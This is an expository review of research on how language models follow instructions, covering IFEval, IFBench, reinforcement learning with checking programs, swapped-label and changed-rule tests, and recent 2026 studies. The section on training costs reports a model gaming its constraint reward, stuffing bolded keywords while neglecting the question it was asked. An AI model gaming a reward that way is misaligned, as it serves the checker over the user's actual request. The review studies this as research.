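IFEval soon stopped being a test of new constraints. Its list of 25 was public, and developers began to write training data based on it. The technical report on Nvidia's Nemotron-4 model, for example, describes combining synthetic requests with IFEval's constraints. By 2025, some models with only 2 billion parameters scored above 80%.

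### Fifty-eight new constraints

Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, introduced IFBench, which has 58 constraints that are not in IFEval. They collected some from people who use chat models and wrote others themselves, keeping those that a Python function could check. The constraints cover counting, ratios, words, sentences, format and copying, and a further group has self-contained tasks such as counting from 10 to 50 and printing only multiples of 7. The researchers attached most of the constraints to unreleased requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, and people checked that each pairing made sense. The benchmark has 300 prompts with at most two constraints each.

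The Allen Institute for AI, or Ai2, where most of the team works, published scores for leading models of mid-2025 on both benchmarks.

| Model | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 95.0 | 69.3 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 91.3 | 42.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 86.1 | 38.0 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 85.6 | 37.3 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 86.3 | 35.0 |

Four of the five lose about 50 points when the constraints change. Gemini 2.5 Pro is an exception, scoring 65.4 on IFEval and 52.3 on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models have overfitted to IFEval's small set of constraints, learning to follow those rather than constraints in general.

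Some of the gap must come from difficulty, however. IFBench asks for ten palindromes of at least five characters, or for words that alternate between odd and even numbers of syllables, which would be hard for anyone. A rough comparison supports this. GPT-4 scored 76.9% on IFEval in the month the benchmark appeared, before any developer could have trained on the published list, while GPT-4.1, a later model, scored below 50% on IFBench when that was new. Each model faced constraints that were new to it, so IFBench is evidently harder, and the table can't show how much of the gap is due to overfitting.

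### Training with the checking program

The same programs can supply the signal for training. Pyatkin and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, receives a score for each and changes its parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. They took requests from a public instruction-tuning dataset and added up to six constraints to each, drawn from IFEval's 25 and from 29 new training constraints that they wrote for the purpose. For every prompt the model wrote 16 answers, and the reward for an answer was the weighted sum of the verdicts on its constraints:

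reward = Σ_i w_i · is_followed(response, constraint_i)

This needs no reference answers, so the researchers could make as many prompts as they wanted. The table shows scores before and after. The base models have no "before" score because they lack the prompt format the benchmark uses.

| Starting model | IFEval before | IFEval after | IFBench before | IFBench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3, 8B assistant | 81.1 | 92.2 | 25.5 | 44.6 |
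| Qwen2.5, 7B assistant | 74.7 | 89.1 | 31.3 | 45.9 |
| OLMo 2 assistant | 61.7 | 74.5 | 16.7 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B base model | – | 87.8 | – | 53.7 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B base model | – | 88.2 | – | 54.1 |

The gain carries over to constraints outside the training list. Tülu 3 improved by 19 points on IFBench and 11 on IFEval, but it started much further from a perfect score on IFBench. It closed 26% of that distance on IFBench and 59% on IFEval. The base models did best on IFBench, which the researchers credit to a prompt format that made the models write out their reasoning before answering.

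#### How new the new constraints were

The training and test lists overlap, even though the test constraints are called "unseen". One constraint, which puts a given keyword at a given position in a given sentence, is in both. Other test constraints closely resemble training ones. The training list asks for a copy of the text between two character positions, and the test list asks for a copy of the text between two word positions. The training list also asks for a palindrome, and the test list asks for ten. Tülu 3's largest gain, from 7.0 to 48.1, was in IFBench's "words" group, which contains several of these close matches. But the group also contains constraints that don't obviously resemble any in training, such as words of prime length, and the researchers don't report scores for individual constraints.

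Four of their other experiments show more precisely how far the training carries.

In one experiment, the model trained on the 29 new constraints plus 5, 10, 15, 20 or all 25 of IFEval's. IFEval scores were highest with all 25, but IFBench scores changed little with the number of IFEval constraints.

The researchers also kept the constraints the same between training and testing and changed only the numbers in them. For a limit on the number of sentences, they trained on values from 20 to 40 and tested on values from 1 to 20. Models trained this way consistently scored lower than models trained on the test range. Training on a wider range that included the test values worked at least as well as training on the test range itself.

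The experiment closest to holding out a task type removed a whole category of constraints from training. Removing length or keyword constraints lowered the IFEval score most, while removing letter-case or format constraints made almost no difference. Before this training, Tülu 3 already met 94.2% of the format constraints but only 68.6% of the length constraints. A category that the model had mostly mastered could be left out without harm. The model's starting level doesn't explain everything, because it was about the same for letter case (82.9%) as for keywords (79.3%).

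Pyatkin and colleagues also compared reinforcement learning with DPO, a method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers. Both started from the same Tülu model and used the same prompts. On IFEval, which tests familiar constraints, reinforcement learning scored 89.7 and DPO 79.7. On IFBench, which tests new ones, the scores were 30.6 and 29.3, so the advantage of reinforcement learning shrank from 10 points to about one.

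#### What the training costs

Rewarding a model only for meeting constraints does little to encourage it to answer the question. One prompt posed a maths problem about a flower shop's profits and required at least 972 words, six highlighted passages and several unrelated keywords. The trained model repeated the keywords in bold. Tülu 3's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general answer quality, fell from 33.5 to 21.3, while its scores on school maths and general knowledge dropped by only one to two points.

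As a remedy, Pyatkin and colleagues added a second model that rates how well a response answers the request. If V is the reward from the checking programs and S is this rating, the final reward F is

F = V + 1 if V > 0 and S > 7
F = V − 0.5 if V > 0 and S ≤ 7
F = V if V ≤ 0

With this reward, the win rate recovered to 31.6 and the IFEval score was 86.1. The IFBench score was 30, only 4.5 points above the starting model, so most of the earlier 19-point gain on new constraints was lost. The run was shorter than the others, at 1,100 steps, which may explain part of the loss, but some of the earlier gain probably came from sacrificing the content of the answer.

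### Constraints that a program cannot check

Many things people ask for, such as a sarcastic tone or an explanation suitable for a six-year-old, have no simple test. In *Instructions are all you need*, Ren, He and colleagues (2025) trained models on 23 constraints that rules can check and 25 that they can't. They used GPT-4o to add constraints to 3,000 requests, then split each request into steps with one constraint, two constraints and so on up to five.

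These steps supplied the training data for a small classifier that judges the constraints rules can't check. If the third step adds "write for a six-year-old", the model's answer to that step is used as an example that meets the constraint, and its answer to the second step, written without that demand, as an example that doesn't. The researchers call the method self-supervised because nobody has to label the examples. The reward for an answer is the average of the rule-based verdicts and the classifier's estimated probabilities that the other constraints are met.

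Ren and colleagues trained eight models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They tested the models on three benchmarks whose constraints resemble those used in training and five they describe as out-of-domain. The averages in the table are calculated from their individual results.

| Benchmark | Relation to training | Average gain over eight models |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Similar | 10.1 |
| CFBench | Similar | 5.3 |
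| FollowBench | Similar | 4.1 |
| MultiChallenge (conversations) | Different | 3.6 |
| ComplexBench (combined constraints) | Different | 3.0 |
| AgentIF (long instructions for software agents) | Different | 2.8 |
| Collie (compositional constraints) | Different | 2.4 |
| WritingBench (scored out of 10) | Different | 0.1 |

The gains are smaller on every out-of-domain benchmark than on the similar ones, but 38 of the 40 out-of-domain results are improvements. In the other two, one model fell from 7.6 to 7.1 on WritingBench and another fell from 47.2 to 46.9 on AgentIF. Some models also got worse on tests of general knowledge and reasoning, even though the researchers had mixed maths and science problems into the training to prevent this. They attribute the decline to a trade-off between following instructions and reasoning.

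"Out-of-domain" is a looser standard here than in IFBench. Training covers 48 kinds of constraint, including style, length, format and role, so a benchmark of long agent instructions is likely to contain many of the same kinds in a new setting. The results are good evidence that constraint following transfers to new settings, but weaker evidence that it transfers to new constraints.

*A Benchmark for Controllable Speaking-Style Captioning in Audio-Language Models* (Chandra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested models that describe how a person speaks. Its 36 instructions differed in form from the models' descriptive training instructions, for instance by requiring a fixed data format. A language model judged the answers. Audio-Flamingo-3 scored 7.3 out of 10 on descriptive instructions but 3.3 on those that required labelled fields, while two other models did well on every format.

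### A familiar and an unfamiliar constraint together

Suppose a bakery owner asks a model for a one-sentence notice that the shop will be closed on Monday, with no commas and no two consecutive words starting with the same letter. The comma ban comes from IFEval and the first-letter rule from IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues' training list contains a rule similar to the IFBench one, which says that no two adjacent words may start with consecutive letters of the alphabet.

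| Notice | No commas | New rule: no repeated first letter | Training rule: no consecutive letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We will shut our bakery on Monday." | Met | Broken by "We will" | Met |
| "Our bakery will be closed on Monday." | Met | Met | Broken by "be closed" |

A model that returns the first notice has understood the request and can follow at least one constraint, so it didn't break the new rule by ignoring constraints altogether. If it has practised the training rule, it may have failed through template retrieval, applying the familiar rule in place of the one in the prompt. A single notice can't show this, because a model that ignored both letter rules might write the same sentence. Evidence would require many answers that avoid consecutive letters but repeat first letters.

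The model may also have understood the new rule and failed to carry it out. Ren and colleagues describe a model whose written reasoning listed all three constraints on a poem about a cat, after which it wrote a poem that broke all three. Careful compliance is especially hard when a rule applies to every pair of words. If a model gets each pair right with probability p, independently of the others, an answer of n words passes with probability

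p^(n − 1)

If a model follows a rule at each word with probability 0.98, independently of the other words, a 51-word answer has about a 0.36 chance of following it throughout. A program that checks whole answers would therefore mark nearly two thirds of them as failures, although the model follows the rule at almost every word. To find out why a model fails, researchers could ask it whether a given sentence obeys the rule, or compare its results on the new rule with its results on an equally demanding rule it was trained on.

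### Scores in 2026

Models have improved a great deal on IFBench since its release. In May 2026 Ai2 reported 82.9% for xAI's Grok 4.20, 77.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 75.9% for GPT-5.5. Three Claude models scored between 54.3% and 58.6%, although one of them, Claude Opus 4.7, was about level with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on a broader index of ability. Grok 4.3 has since ranked first, with 83.3%, on the *IFBench Benchmark* page of Artificial Analysis, an independent company that runs its own tests.

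The gap between scores on old and new constraints has also narrowed. LLM Stats lists Qwen3.5-27B at 95.0 on IFEval and 76.5 on IFBench, a gap of 18.5 points. The gap was 48 points for Qwen 3 32B, a slightly larger model from the previous generation.

We can't tell from these scores whether the newer models are better at handling constraints they have never met. Pyatkin and colleagues released IFBench's constraints and checking programs in 2025, together with a training method, so the constraints are now as public as IFEval's were. Even developers who didn't train on the benchmark itself may have trained their models on very similar constraints. Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis told Ai2 that instruction following rarely improves as a by-product of training for coding or tool use, and that scores cluster by developer. If he is right, the differences between developers probably reflect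 how much each has trained for this skill. To learn more about how models handle new constraints, researchers would need a set that no developer has seen.

### From a new constraint to a new task type

Success on a truly new constraint is in one way better evidence that a model uses its instructions than success on held-out NLI. T0++ did well on NLI even when the prompt asked about grammar. But a request for a bakery notice doesn't suggest that neighbouring words must start with different letters, so a model that reliably follows this rule when the prompt includes it, and not otherwise, must be using the words that state it.

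Adding an output constraint doesn't change the underlying task. A model asked to write a notice under a new constraint is still writing a notice, as it has many times before, and the constraint only limits which notices are acceptable. A new task type requires a different kind of judgement. Constraints that a program can check mostly concern surface features of a text, such as its letters or word count, so even a perfect score on new ones would be weak evidence that a model can make such judgements.

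A model can follow constraints well and still do poorly at other tasks. After training on constraints alone, the base version of Qwen2.5 met 53.7% of the constraints in IFBench, more than Claude 4 Sonnet, but it won only 1.1% of its comparisons on AlpacaEval 2 and solved 15.3% of the school maths problems in GSM8K.

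## Instructions that contradict a familiar task

Some instructions change the judgement a model must make, rather than only constraining its output. If a prompt asks for "yes" exactly when the second sentence does not follow from the first, a model that answers the usual NLI question will give the wrong answer whenever it judges the entailment correctly. Several teams have used such instructions to test whether a model follows the instruction or does the familiar task it resembles.

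### What pursuit of the stated aim means

An instruction states, directly or by implication, which outputs count as success. Let c(I, x, y) be 1 if output y is a success for input x under instruction I, and 0 otherwise. A model pursues the stated aim over a range of instructions R if

c(I, x, M(I, x)) = 1 for every I in R, and every x for which the model is able to produce a successful output

The range must include conflicting instructions, so that for some input no single output satisfies both. Otherwise a model could meet the condition by responding to each input the same way whatever the instruction. "Aim" means the task the instruction specifies and does not imply that the model has desires. Pursuit is a matter of degree, because a model may meet the condition for sentiment questions but not for natural language inference (NLI).

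Pursuing the stated aim is more compatible with ability selection than with template retrieval, because a model could choose and combine abilities from pretraining to meet the criterion in the instruction. Conflicting instructions therefore mainly test whether a model pursues the stated aim or retrieves a template.

### Two models with the same score

Suppose two models, A and B, have never been tuned on natural language inference (NLI). Researchers give them 100 pairs of sentences and ask for "yes" if the second sentence follows from the first and "no" if it doesn't. Both get the same 80 pairs right. For the pair "The ferry stayed in port all day" and "The ferry sailed at noon", both answer "no".

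The researchers then ask for "yes" exactly when the second sentence does not follow. Model A now answers "yes" to the ferry pair, reverses all its other answers, and scores 80 again. Model B gives the same answers as before, so it is right only on the 20 pairs it got wrong before. The first test could not have distinguished the two models, even with more pairs, because the instruction and the familiar question always had the same answer.

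Most real models fall somewhere between A and B. If there are two possible answers, a is a model's accuracy on the ordinary version, and f is the share of items on which it follows the reversed instruction, then its accuracy r on the reversed version is

r = f · a + (1 − f)(1 − a), which gives f = (r + a − 1) / (2a − 1)

A model with a = 0.9 and r = 0.5 judges nine pairs out of ten correctly but follows the reversed instruction on half the items, so it scores the same as a model that guesses. The formula assumes that the model judges the items equally well under both instructions.

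### The argument and its weak points

The argument for testing models with conflicting instructions runs as follows:

1. A model that pursues the stated aim, and is able to do what the instruction asks, gives the answer that the instruction defines as correct.
2. A model that retrieves a template treats the item as an example of a familiar task and gives the familiar answer.
3. When an instruction contradicts the familiar task, these two answers differ.
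4. So the answers to such items show which account describes the model better.

The first premise applies only to models that can do the task, so a failure may show a lack of ability. Reversing an answer takes an extra step, and a model that must reply with one word has no room to write that step down. Researchers can check that the model does the ordinary task well, understands the changed rule, and succeeds with more help. They can also look at the errors. Giving the familiar answer nearly every time fits template retrieval, whereas scattered errors suggest that the task is too hard. The problem remains, though, because a model that can't carry out a reversal may also fall back on the familiar answer.

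One objection to counting success is that the model may have learned a template for reversal. For example, one task in Super-NaturalInstructions asks for the middle that makes a story incoherent. If a model's tuning data contain many requests for wrong or opposite answers, the nearest training example to a reversed item may also be reversed, and the second premise fails. This is a good reason to distrust success on one simple reversal, especially after a test has been published. The objection is weaker when a model succeeds on many different rule changes, because a model that can identify the change a prompt asks for and apply it to the task at hand already does most of what the definition requires.

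A model might also treat a contradictory instruction as a mistake. A helpful person told to write "contradiction" whenever one sentence entails another might suspect a misprint and use the normal label. The wording of the prompt therefore matters, and some of the tests below rule out this possibility better than others.

### Reversed labels

Li, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-following Evaluation through Verbalizer Manipulation*, kept each classification task the same and changed the labels the model had to use. They used nine datasets with two possible answers each, covering sentiment, NLI, paraphrase and whether a film description is subjective. In the natural version, the model should label a positive film review "positive", "1" or "yes". In the neutral version, it should use unrelated words, such as "foo" for positive and "bar" for negative. In the unnatural version, the natural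 labels are swapped, so the right output for the review "lovely and poignant" is "negative". That example comes from *Instruction-Following Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), which reuses the method for models that also take images.

Each test had 100 examples, and the prompts contained no solved cases. Small models did worse with neutral labels than with natural ones, but the strongest OpenAI models did almost as well with both. Swapped labels were much harder. Flan-T5, with up to 11 billion parameters, and OPT-IML, with up to 30 billion, scored well below chance. As model size increased, OPT-IML got worse, while Flan-T5 got worse and then partly recovered.

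A score far below guessing means that the models mostly gave the familiar answer, as template retrieval predicts. But Flan-T5 had probably been tuned on several of these datasets, since the original FLAN collection contained RTE, SST-2, QQP and MRPC. For that model, the test shows how strongly it keeps to trained tasks rather than how it handles a held-out task type.

The table shows the average accuracy of two stronger models when the labels were the datasets' own answer names, either in their usual roles or swapped.

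| Model | Usual labels, instruction only | Usual labels, four solved examples | Swapped labels, instruction only | Swapped labels, four solved examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 81.8 | 85.1 | 52.1 | 56.4 |
| GPT-4 | 89.4 | 91.7 | 58.4 | 88.4 |

Average accuracy on swapped labels is near 50% because the models followed the swap almost perfectly on some datasets and hardly at all on others. Li and colleagues describe these scores as similar to random guessing, but the results for individual datasets don't fit that description. On SST-2, swapping the labels lowered GPT-4's accuracy by only 5 points and ChatGPT's not at all. On SICK, an NLI dataset, it lowered their accuracy by 99 and 96 points. Accuracy can fall by 99 points only if the model gets almost everything right under the usual labels and almost everything wrong under the swapped ones. GPT-4 therefore judged the sentence pairs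 correctly but kept using the usual labels for nearly all of them.

Four solved examples raised GPT-4's score on swapped labels by 30 points. By the formula above, the share of items on which it followed the instruction rose from roughly 61% to 96%. GPT-4 could therefore reverse its answers, so inability can't explain most of its earlier failures. The examples may have helped by showing that the swap was intentional. ChatGPT gained only 4 points from them.

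Li and colleagues suggest that NLI suffers more than sentiment because it needs more reasoning. Consistent with this, asking the models to think step by step improved NLI considerably but did little for sentiment. Even then, GPT-4 scored 24 points lower on NLI than it did with the usual labels. The explanation works less well for paraphrase. Both models kept their accuracy on QQP, but only GPT-4 kept it on MRPC, which asks for the same judgement about news sentences. ChatGPT lost much of its accuracy there.

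### Familiar tasks under changed rules

Swapping a task's labels changes only how the model reports its answer. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, instead changed the rules of eleven tasks that language models normally do well, so that the model had to work out a different answer. In one task the model adds two-digit numbers in base nine, where the digits run from 0 to 8, so 45 + 36 is 82 rather than 81 as in base ten.

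Another task uses the card game SET. Three cards form a set if, for each of four attributes (colour, shape, shading and number), they are all the same or all different. The changed rule for number requires exactly two of the three cards to match. In one item, the model sees a card with two open green ovals and a card with one solid green diamond, and must find the third card on the board. Under the usual rule, that card has three striped green squiggles. Under the changed rule, it has one or two.

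The researchers also tested whether the models understood each change by asking a much simpler question under the same rule, such as which number comes next in base nine. The table shows results for GPT-4, the strongest model they tested, when prompted to think step by step.

| Task | Changed rule | Usual rule | Changed rule, accuracy | Comprehension check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base nine | 98.2 | 38.6 | 90.0 |
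| Working out what a Python program returns | Lists count from 1 instead of 0 | 73.5 | 24.8 | 90.9 |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap places | 87.8 | 53.6 | 100.0 |
| Completing a SET | Exactly two numbers match | 100.0 | 61.0 | 96.0 |

GPT-4 usually understood the changed rule but still did much worse. On chess openings it was barely above chance. Familiarity made a large difference. Without working step by step, the model scored 82.3 in base eight and 23.4 in base nine. Base eight is no easier in principle, but it is common in computing, and the researchers think the models have seen it more often. This is the pattern we would expect from template retrieval if the common variants have templates of their own.

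These results are weaker evidence about instructions than the swapped-label results. A model can get a base-nine sum wrong by adding in base ten or by making a mistake in base nine, and the accuracy score doesn't distinguish the two. Sixteen solved examples raised GPT-4's accuracy in base nine to 88.4%, against 99.9% in base ten, so examples in the prompt could remove much of the difficulty. The models also scored above chance on most of the changed tasks, and models that did well under the usual rule tended to do better under the changed one. Wu and colleagues conclude that general and memorised procedures coexist in the same model.

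### Doing something with a known answer

*KCIF*, a benchmark from IBM (Murthy, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), tests whether models can find the answer to a multiple-choice question and then make a simple change to it. The questions come from five datasets, including BoolQ and Winogrande, with added instructions such as to print the right answer backwards, or to increase it by one if it is a number. If the right option is 38, the model should output "39". The baseline is the model's accuracy when it only has to give the letter of the right option. The last column shows how much of that accuracy the model lost, on average, under the added instructions.

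| Model | Baseline accuracy | Average relative loss |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 36% | 90.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 55% | 56.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 32B | 79% | 39.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 72B | 81% | 37.3% |
| GPT-4o | 81% | 36.2% |
| Llama 3.1, 405B | 83% | 41.0% |

Larger models lost less, but the loss levelled off at over a third. Some of this is surely a lack of ability, because language models process text in pieces longer than a letter, which makes it hard for them to spell words backwards. But adding one to a number is easy for such a model, and instructions to do so still lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 32 percentage points. Murthy and colleagues also included instructions that did not apply, such as a change to numerical answers when the right answer was a word. These should have made no difference, yet they lowered performance by a further 5 to 30%.

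In these items the familiar task is a step towards the required output, but the conflict is sharper when the input itself looks like a request. *LLMs can be easily Confused by Instructional Distractions* (2025) tested models on translating, rewriting, proofreading or changing the style of texts that were themselves tasks. For example, a model told to translate "What is the capital of Peru?" into French should output the question in French, but it may answer "Lima" instead. When the inputs were questions like this, average accuracy was 5.1%, and in most failures the model had tried to answer the question. When the inputs were maths problems, average accuracy was 73.8%.

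Inability probably doesn't explain these failures, since the models tested included GPT-4o, which can easily translate or proofread a short question. The form of the input determined which task the models performed, much as the layout of a sentence pair did for T0++ in Webson and Pavlick's test with a question about grammar. Using a larger model may not help. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026), which uses similar instructions, reports an inverse scaling law, in which larger models are worse at resisting distracting instructions.

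### Instructions that go against training conventions

Annotators who write answers for instruction tuning follow conventions such as answering correctly, spelling properly, commenting their code and arranging advice in lists. *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,012 questions, half in English and half in Chinese, that reverse such conventions in eight ways. One item asks for ten pieces of advice on building a good physique without separate paragraphs or lists. Another asks ten easy questions, such as what a baby dog is called, but allows only five correct answers. Language models graded the answers, and their verdicts matched those of human experts in 98% of the cases used to check them.

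The table shows overall English scores for some of the models, and the scores on the items that ask for deliberately wrong answers.

| Model | Overall, English | Wrong answers, English | Wrong answers, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 (high) | 75.7 | 78.9 | 88.2 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 73.7 | 75.3 | 77.8 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 54.2 | 58.4 | 94.6 |
| Qwen3-235B, not thinking | 40.3 | 21.9 | 20.4 |
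| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 49.2 | 57.4 | 93.2 |
| Qwen3-30B, not thinking | 30.4 | 14.3 | 6.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 34.4 | 0.0 | 26.2 |

"Thinking" models write out their reasoning before they answer, which made more difference here than size did. The 30-billion-parameter Qwen model with reasoning beat the 235-billion-parameter version without it. When the task is to give wrong answers, reasoning lets the model plan which questions to get wrong, so the gain may come partly from ability and partly from following the instruction more closely.

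The two thinking Qwen models scored about 36 points higher when asked for deliberate errors in Chinese than in English. A model that was following the instruction should do about equally well in two languages it knows, so their compliance probably depends on something in their training besides the content of the request. Truthfulness training may also make models less likely to give wrong answers on request. In English, GPT-4.1 scored 82.9 when told not to comment its code but 30.8 when asked for wrong answers, so failing at the second task doesn't show that a model ignores instructions in general.

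One of the eight types presents a problem whose listed options are all wrong, and a model passes by noticing the flaw. The prompt doesn't instruct the model to depart from its usual behaviour. Thinking lowered Qwen3-235B's English score on this type from 34.8 to 5.9. The overall score combines this type with those in which an explicit instruction conflicts with a habit.

Reasoning does not always help. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) introduced MathIF, which tests whether models follow additional instructions while solving maths problems. Models with stronger reasoning often complied less, especially as their outputs got longer. Simple remedies improved compliance somewhat but made the maths worse. These results are compatible with reasoning helping elsewhere if room to reason helps a model act on an instruction, while training that rewards only correct solutions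 weakens its tendency to do so. MathIF's instructions accompany the maths problem without changing its answer, so it tests competition for the model's attention more than contradiction.

### The study of July 2026

Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, ran the most direct version of the test on recent models. They used five sizes of Qwen3.5, from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, and three tasks with three datasets each. In every task, the model received the same items under a standard instruction and a conflicting one:

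- for multiple-choice questions, to choose an incorrect option;
- for sentiment, to give the opposite label;
- for maths word problems, to return twice the answer.

The researchers wrote each instruction in three wordings and averaged the results. Some wordings make clear that the instruction is not a misprint. One tells the model to find the correct option but not select it, and to select an incorrect one instead.

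The researchers scored both versions against the original answers, so a high score under the conflicting instruction is bad. Each cell below gives the percentage of responses that match the original answers, first under the standard instruction and then under the conflicting one, for one dataset per task.

| Model size | Science questions (ARC) | Sentiment of short comments | Maths word problems (MAWPS) |
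|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 65.0 / 56.3 | 88.1 / 89.0 | 27.0 / 27.3 |
| 2B | 80.3 / 76.6 | 89.8 / 83.4 | 39.8 / 11.4 |
| 4B | 91.7 / 34.7 | 90.0 / 31.9 | 71.3 / 18.6 |
| 9B | 94.5 / 20.0 | 89.3 / 22.8 | 80.7 / 4.2 |
| 27B | 97.5 / 0.8 | 90.2 / 10.0 | 93.6 / 5.6 |

The sentiment column closely matches the thought experiment. The smallest and largest models differ by only two points under the standard instruction. When told to give the opposite label, the smallest model behaves like model B and still reports the true sentiment 89% of the time. The largest behaves like model A and reports the true sentiment for about 10% of the comments. This is the result we would expect if it always reversed its judgement, because it misjudges about 10% of them.

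To separate disobedience from incompetence, Farajidizaji and Raina also calculated a failure rate. It is the share of items on which a model gave the original answer under the conflicting instruction, counting only those it had answered correctly under the standard one:

failure rate = P(original answer under the conflicting instruction | correct under the standard instruction)

On sentiment, the smallest model's failure rate was between 94% and 98%, and the largest model's was between 2% and 9%. On multiple-choice questions, the rate fell from between 71% and 96% for the smallest model to between 1% and 4% for the largest. The researchers write that the failure rates of small models approach 100%, but on maths the smallest model's rate was about 61% on all three datasets. A low rate on maths is also weaker evidence that a model followed the instruction, because the measure doesn't count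 a response as a failure if it is neither the original answer nor its double.

The improvement with size was also not always steady. On MultiArith, another set of word problems, the 27-billion-parameter model failed 17.7% of the time and the 9-billion-parameter model 5.2%. On sentences from financial news, the 9-billion-parameter model failed 57% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 47 points across the three wordings. It must have mostly complied with one wording and mostly failed with another, although all three mean the same thing. If the model were pursuing the stated aim, its results would not differ this much between wordings.

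The researchers also switched off written reasoning and, for the first two tasks, read the model's choice from the probabilities it gave to the permitted answers as its first word. Small models therefore could not find the answer first and then change it. Their failures show how they respond immediately, and they might do better if they could reason in writing.

Between 2023 and 2026, models of similar size became much better at this kind of test. When instructions swapped the labels, OPT-IML with 30 billion parameters mostly gave the familiar answer, whereas Qwen3.5 with 27 billion almost always reversed its answer. But ChatGPT and GPT-4 could already reverse sentiment in 2023. They failed on NLI, which the 2026 study does not include, so it can't show whether newer models still fail on it. Newer models may also have been trained on many more requests for opposite or incorrect answers, which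 would make their success on simple reversals somewhat weaker evidence that they pursue the stated aim than the same result would have been in 2023.

### How people carry out new instructions

Li and colleagues say people can easily follow instructions with swapped labels, and Wu and colleagues suppose people could adapt to changed rules given enough time, but neither team tested people on its items. Kumar (2026), in *Are Humans Evolved Instruction Followers?*, reviews the psychology of a related ability, rapid instructed task learning, which is the ability to perform a new task correctly at the first attempt after only hearing or reading how to do it.

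Laboratory experiments give good evidence that people can follow new instructions without practice. Given a description of arbitrary pairings between new stimuli and responses, people carry them out at once with high accuracy, whereas macaques often need many rounds of practice to learn even simple pairings. Kanzi, a bonobo, could carry out dozens of simple English commands, such as putting a ball on some pine needles, roughly at the level of a human toddler.

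Kumar proposes that evolution gave people a bias towards treating language as a guide to action, and that this bias does for people what instruction tuning does for a language model. His paper is a position paper with no experiment of its own. It cites a study in which children copied an adult's unnecessary actions while chimpanzees skipped them, but those children were imitating a demonstration rather than acting on a description. Adults' high accuracy could also have a simpler explanation, which is that they have had years of practice at following instructions of every kind. Kumar does draw testable predictions from his view. For example, disrupting the lateral prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, while someone receives instructions should impair new tasks more than well-practised ones.

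Arbitrary pairings also correspond to Li and colleagues' neutral labels, which the strongest models of 2023 already handled almost as well as natural ones. The closer human parallel to a contradictory instruction is the Stroop task, in which people see a colour word such as "red" printed in blue and have to name the ink colour. They are slower and make more mistakes than when word and ink agree, but they usually answer correctly. So the familiar response interferes for people too, and they mostly overcome it by taking longer. Kumar suggests giving people and instruction-tuned models the same new tasks. If some of those tasks reversed a familiar one, the results would show how closely a model with room to reason resembles a person with time to think.
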